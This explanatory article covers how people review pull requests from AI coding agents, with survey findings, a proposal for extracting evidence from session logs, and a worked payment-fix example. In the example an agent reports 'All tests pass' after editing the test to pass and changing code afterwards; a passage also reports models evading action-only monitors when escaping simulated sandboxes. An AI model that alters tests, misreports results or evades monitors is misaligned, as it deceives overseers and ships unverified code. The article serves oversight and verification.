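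Review by another agent is a weak substitute for human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. When developers adopted an agent's suggestion, the code tended to grow longer and more complex. Rejected suggestions aren't always wrong, but the large gap suggests that many weren't useful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that an analysis of the same number of conversations found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

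Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. While doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, respondents were also less likely to treat test coverage as enough and more likely to rely on their own reasoning through the critical cases (55.2%, compared with 28.5%).

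These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Agents often produce long changes, so complexity may matter more than whether the reviewer knows that an agent wrote them.

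Few reviewers have time to read a full transcript, so Estes and colleagues propose extracting a short summary from it. Their program would find edits, test runs and reverted changes, and attach the relevant log step to each. A checker would then confirm that each step exists and contains the quoted text. The summary would label the model's reasoning as the agent's explanation, so that reviewers don't mistake it for observed fact.

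They also asked which of eleven reviewers' questions could be answered from an agent's log. The log directly shows where the change came from, but it cannot show whether someone with specialist knowledge has checked it. The other nine questions, including whether the change works, can be only partly answered from the log. If it shows a passing test, for example, the reviewer still has to judge whether that test exercised the change.

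Estes and colleagues have not yet tested the summaries on reviewers. They plan to compare people who see only the diff, the raw log or the extracted evidence, mainly by how often each group approves incorrect changes. That is the right measure because a summary could do harm if it only made reviewers faster or more confident. An earlier experiment they cite gives some reason to expect a short summary to do better, since giving AI reviewers the full log didn't produce the best balance between catching bad changes and accepting good ones.

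Some companies use automated monitors to read these records. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions.

### Reviewing the payment fix

Suppose the agent's pull request changes `charges.py` and `test_charges.py`, and its description reads "Fixed the rounding error. All tests pass." The reviewer opens the session link and finds this sequence:

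| Time | Entry in the session log |
|---|---|
| 10:14 | Runs the payment test: 1 failed |
| 10:19 | Edits `charges.py` |
| 10:21 | Runs the payment test: 1 failed |
| 10:26 | Edits `test_charges.py` |
| 10:27 | Runs the payment test: 1 passed |
| 10:31 | Edits `charges.py` again |
| 10:32 | Commits and pushes |

The test passed, but the agent edited `charges.py` again four minutes later, so the passing run didn't test the code in the pull request. The log also shows that the test started passing only after the agent changed the test itself. Both changes may be justified, since the last edit might only fix a comment and the old test might have expected the wrong total. Neither the diff nor the description shows the order of events.

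The reviewer needs a run on a clean machine to find out whether the pushed code passes. The company's build server can do this, and the result will include the exact commit it tested. But build servers usually take their instructions from the branch under review, so the reviewer should check that the agent didn't change those instructions or set the test to be skipped. A passing check may also follow several failed attempts. For example, Cursor's agents automatically respond to build failures in their own pull requests, up to ten times per pull request.

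Whether the agent weakened the test is harder to determine. The comparison on GitHub shows every changed line, including changes to shared test settings that could replace the payment provider with a stand-in. The reviewer can then run both versions of the test against both versions of the code:

| | Old `charges.py` | New `charges.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | Fails, which is the original problem | Should pass |
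| New test | Should fail | Should pass |

If the new test passes on the old code, it no longer detects the bug. If the old test fails on the new code, either the bug is still there or the old test was wrong, and someone who knows how refunds should work has to decide which. These runs take a few minutes and don't depend on anything the agent reported. They should be done on a machine with only the Stripe test key, since the new code is still untrusted.

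The session log shows that the agent ran the test, but not which hosts the test contacted. Docker's log of connection decisions would show those hosts. On Copilot, the absence of a firewall warning could mean either that the test reached Stripe or that it never tried. Cursor can report the network policy in force during a run, which shows where the agent was allowed to connect but not where it did. A team using Claude Code may have no record of host names.

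The reviewer can confirm the most important connection, the one to Stripe, in Stripe's own records. If the test prints the ID of each simulated charge, the reviewer can look it up in Stripe's test data, where an invented ID won't appear. Other sessions may use the same key, so the test should also attach the agent's session ID to the charge as metadata. A matching charge proves that something with access to the key contacted Stripe. The agent could have made the charge with a separate command instead of the test, but that command should then appear in the session log.

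Stripe's records can't show that the agent contacted nobody else. For that, the reviewer needs a complete log from a firewall that all of the sandbox's traffic has to pass through. A company that hosts the sandbox itself can keep such a log, as long as the log includes the connection to the model provider. The log would show that the session sent data to Anthropic, but the company couldn't tell what that data was without decrypting the traffic.
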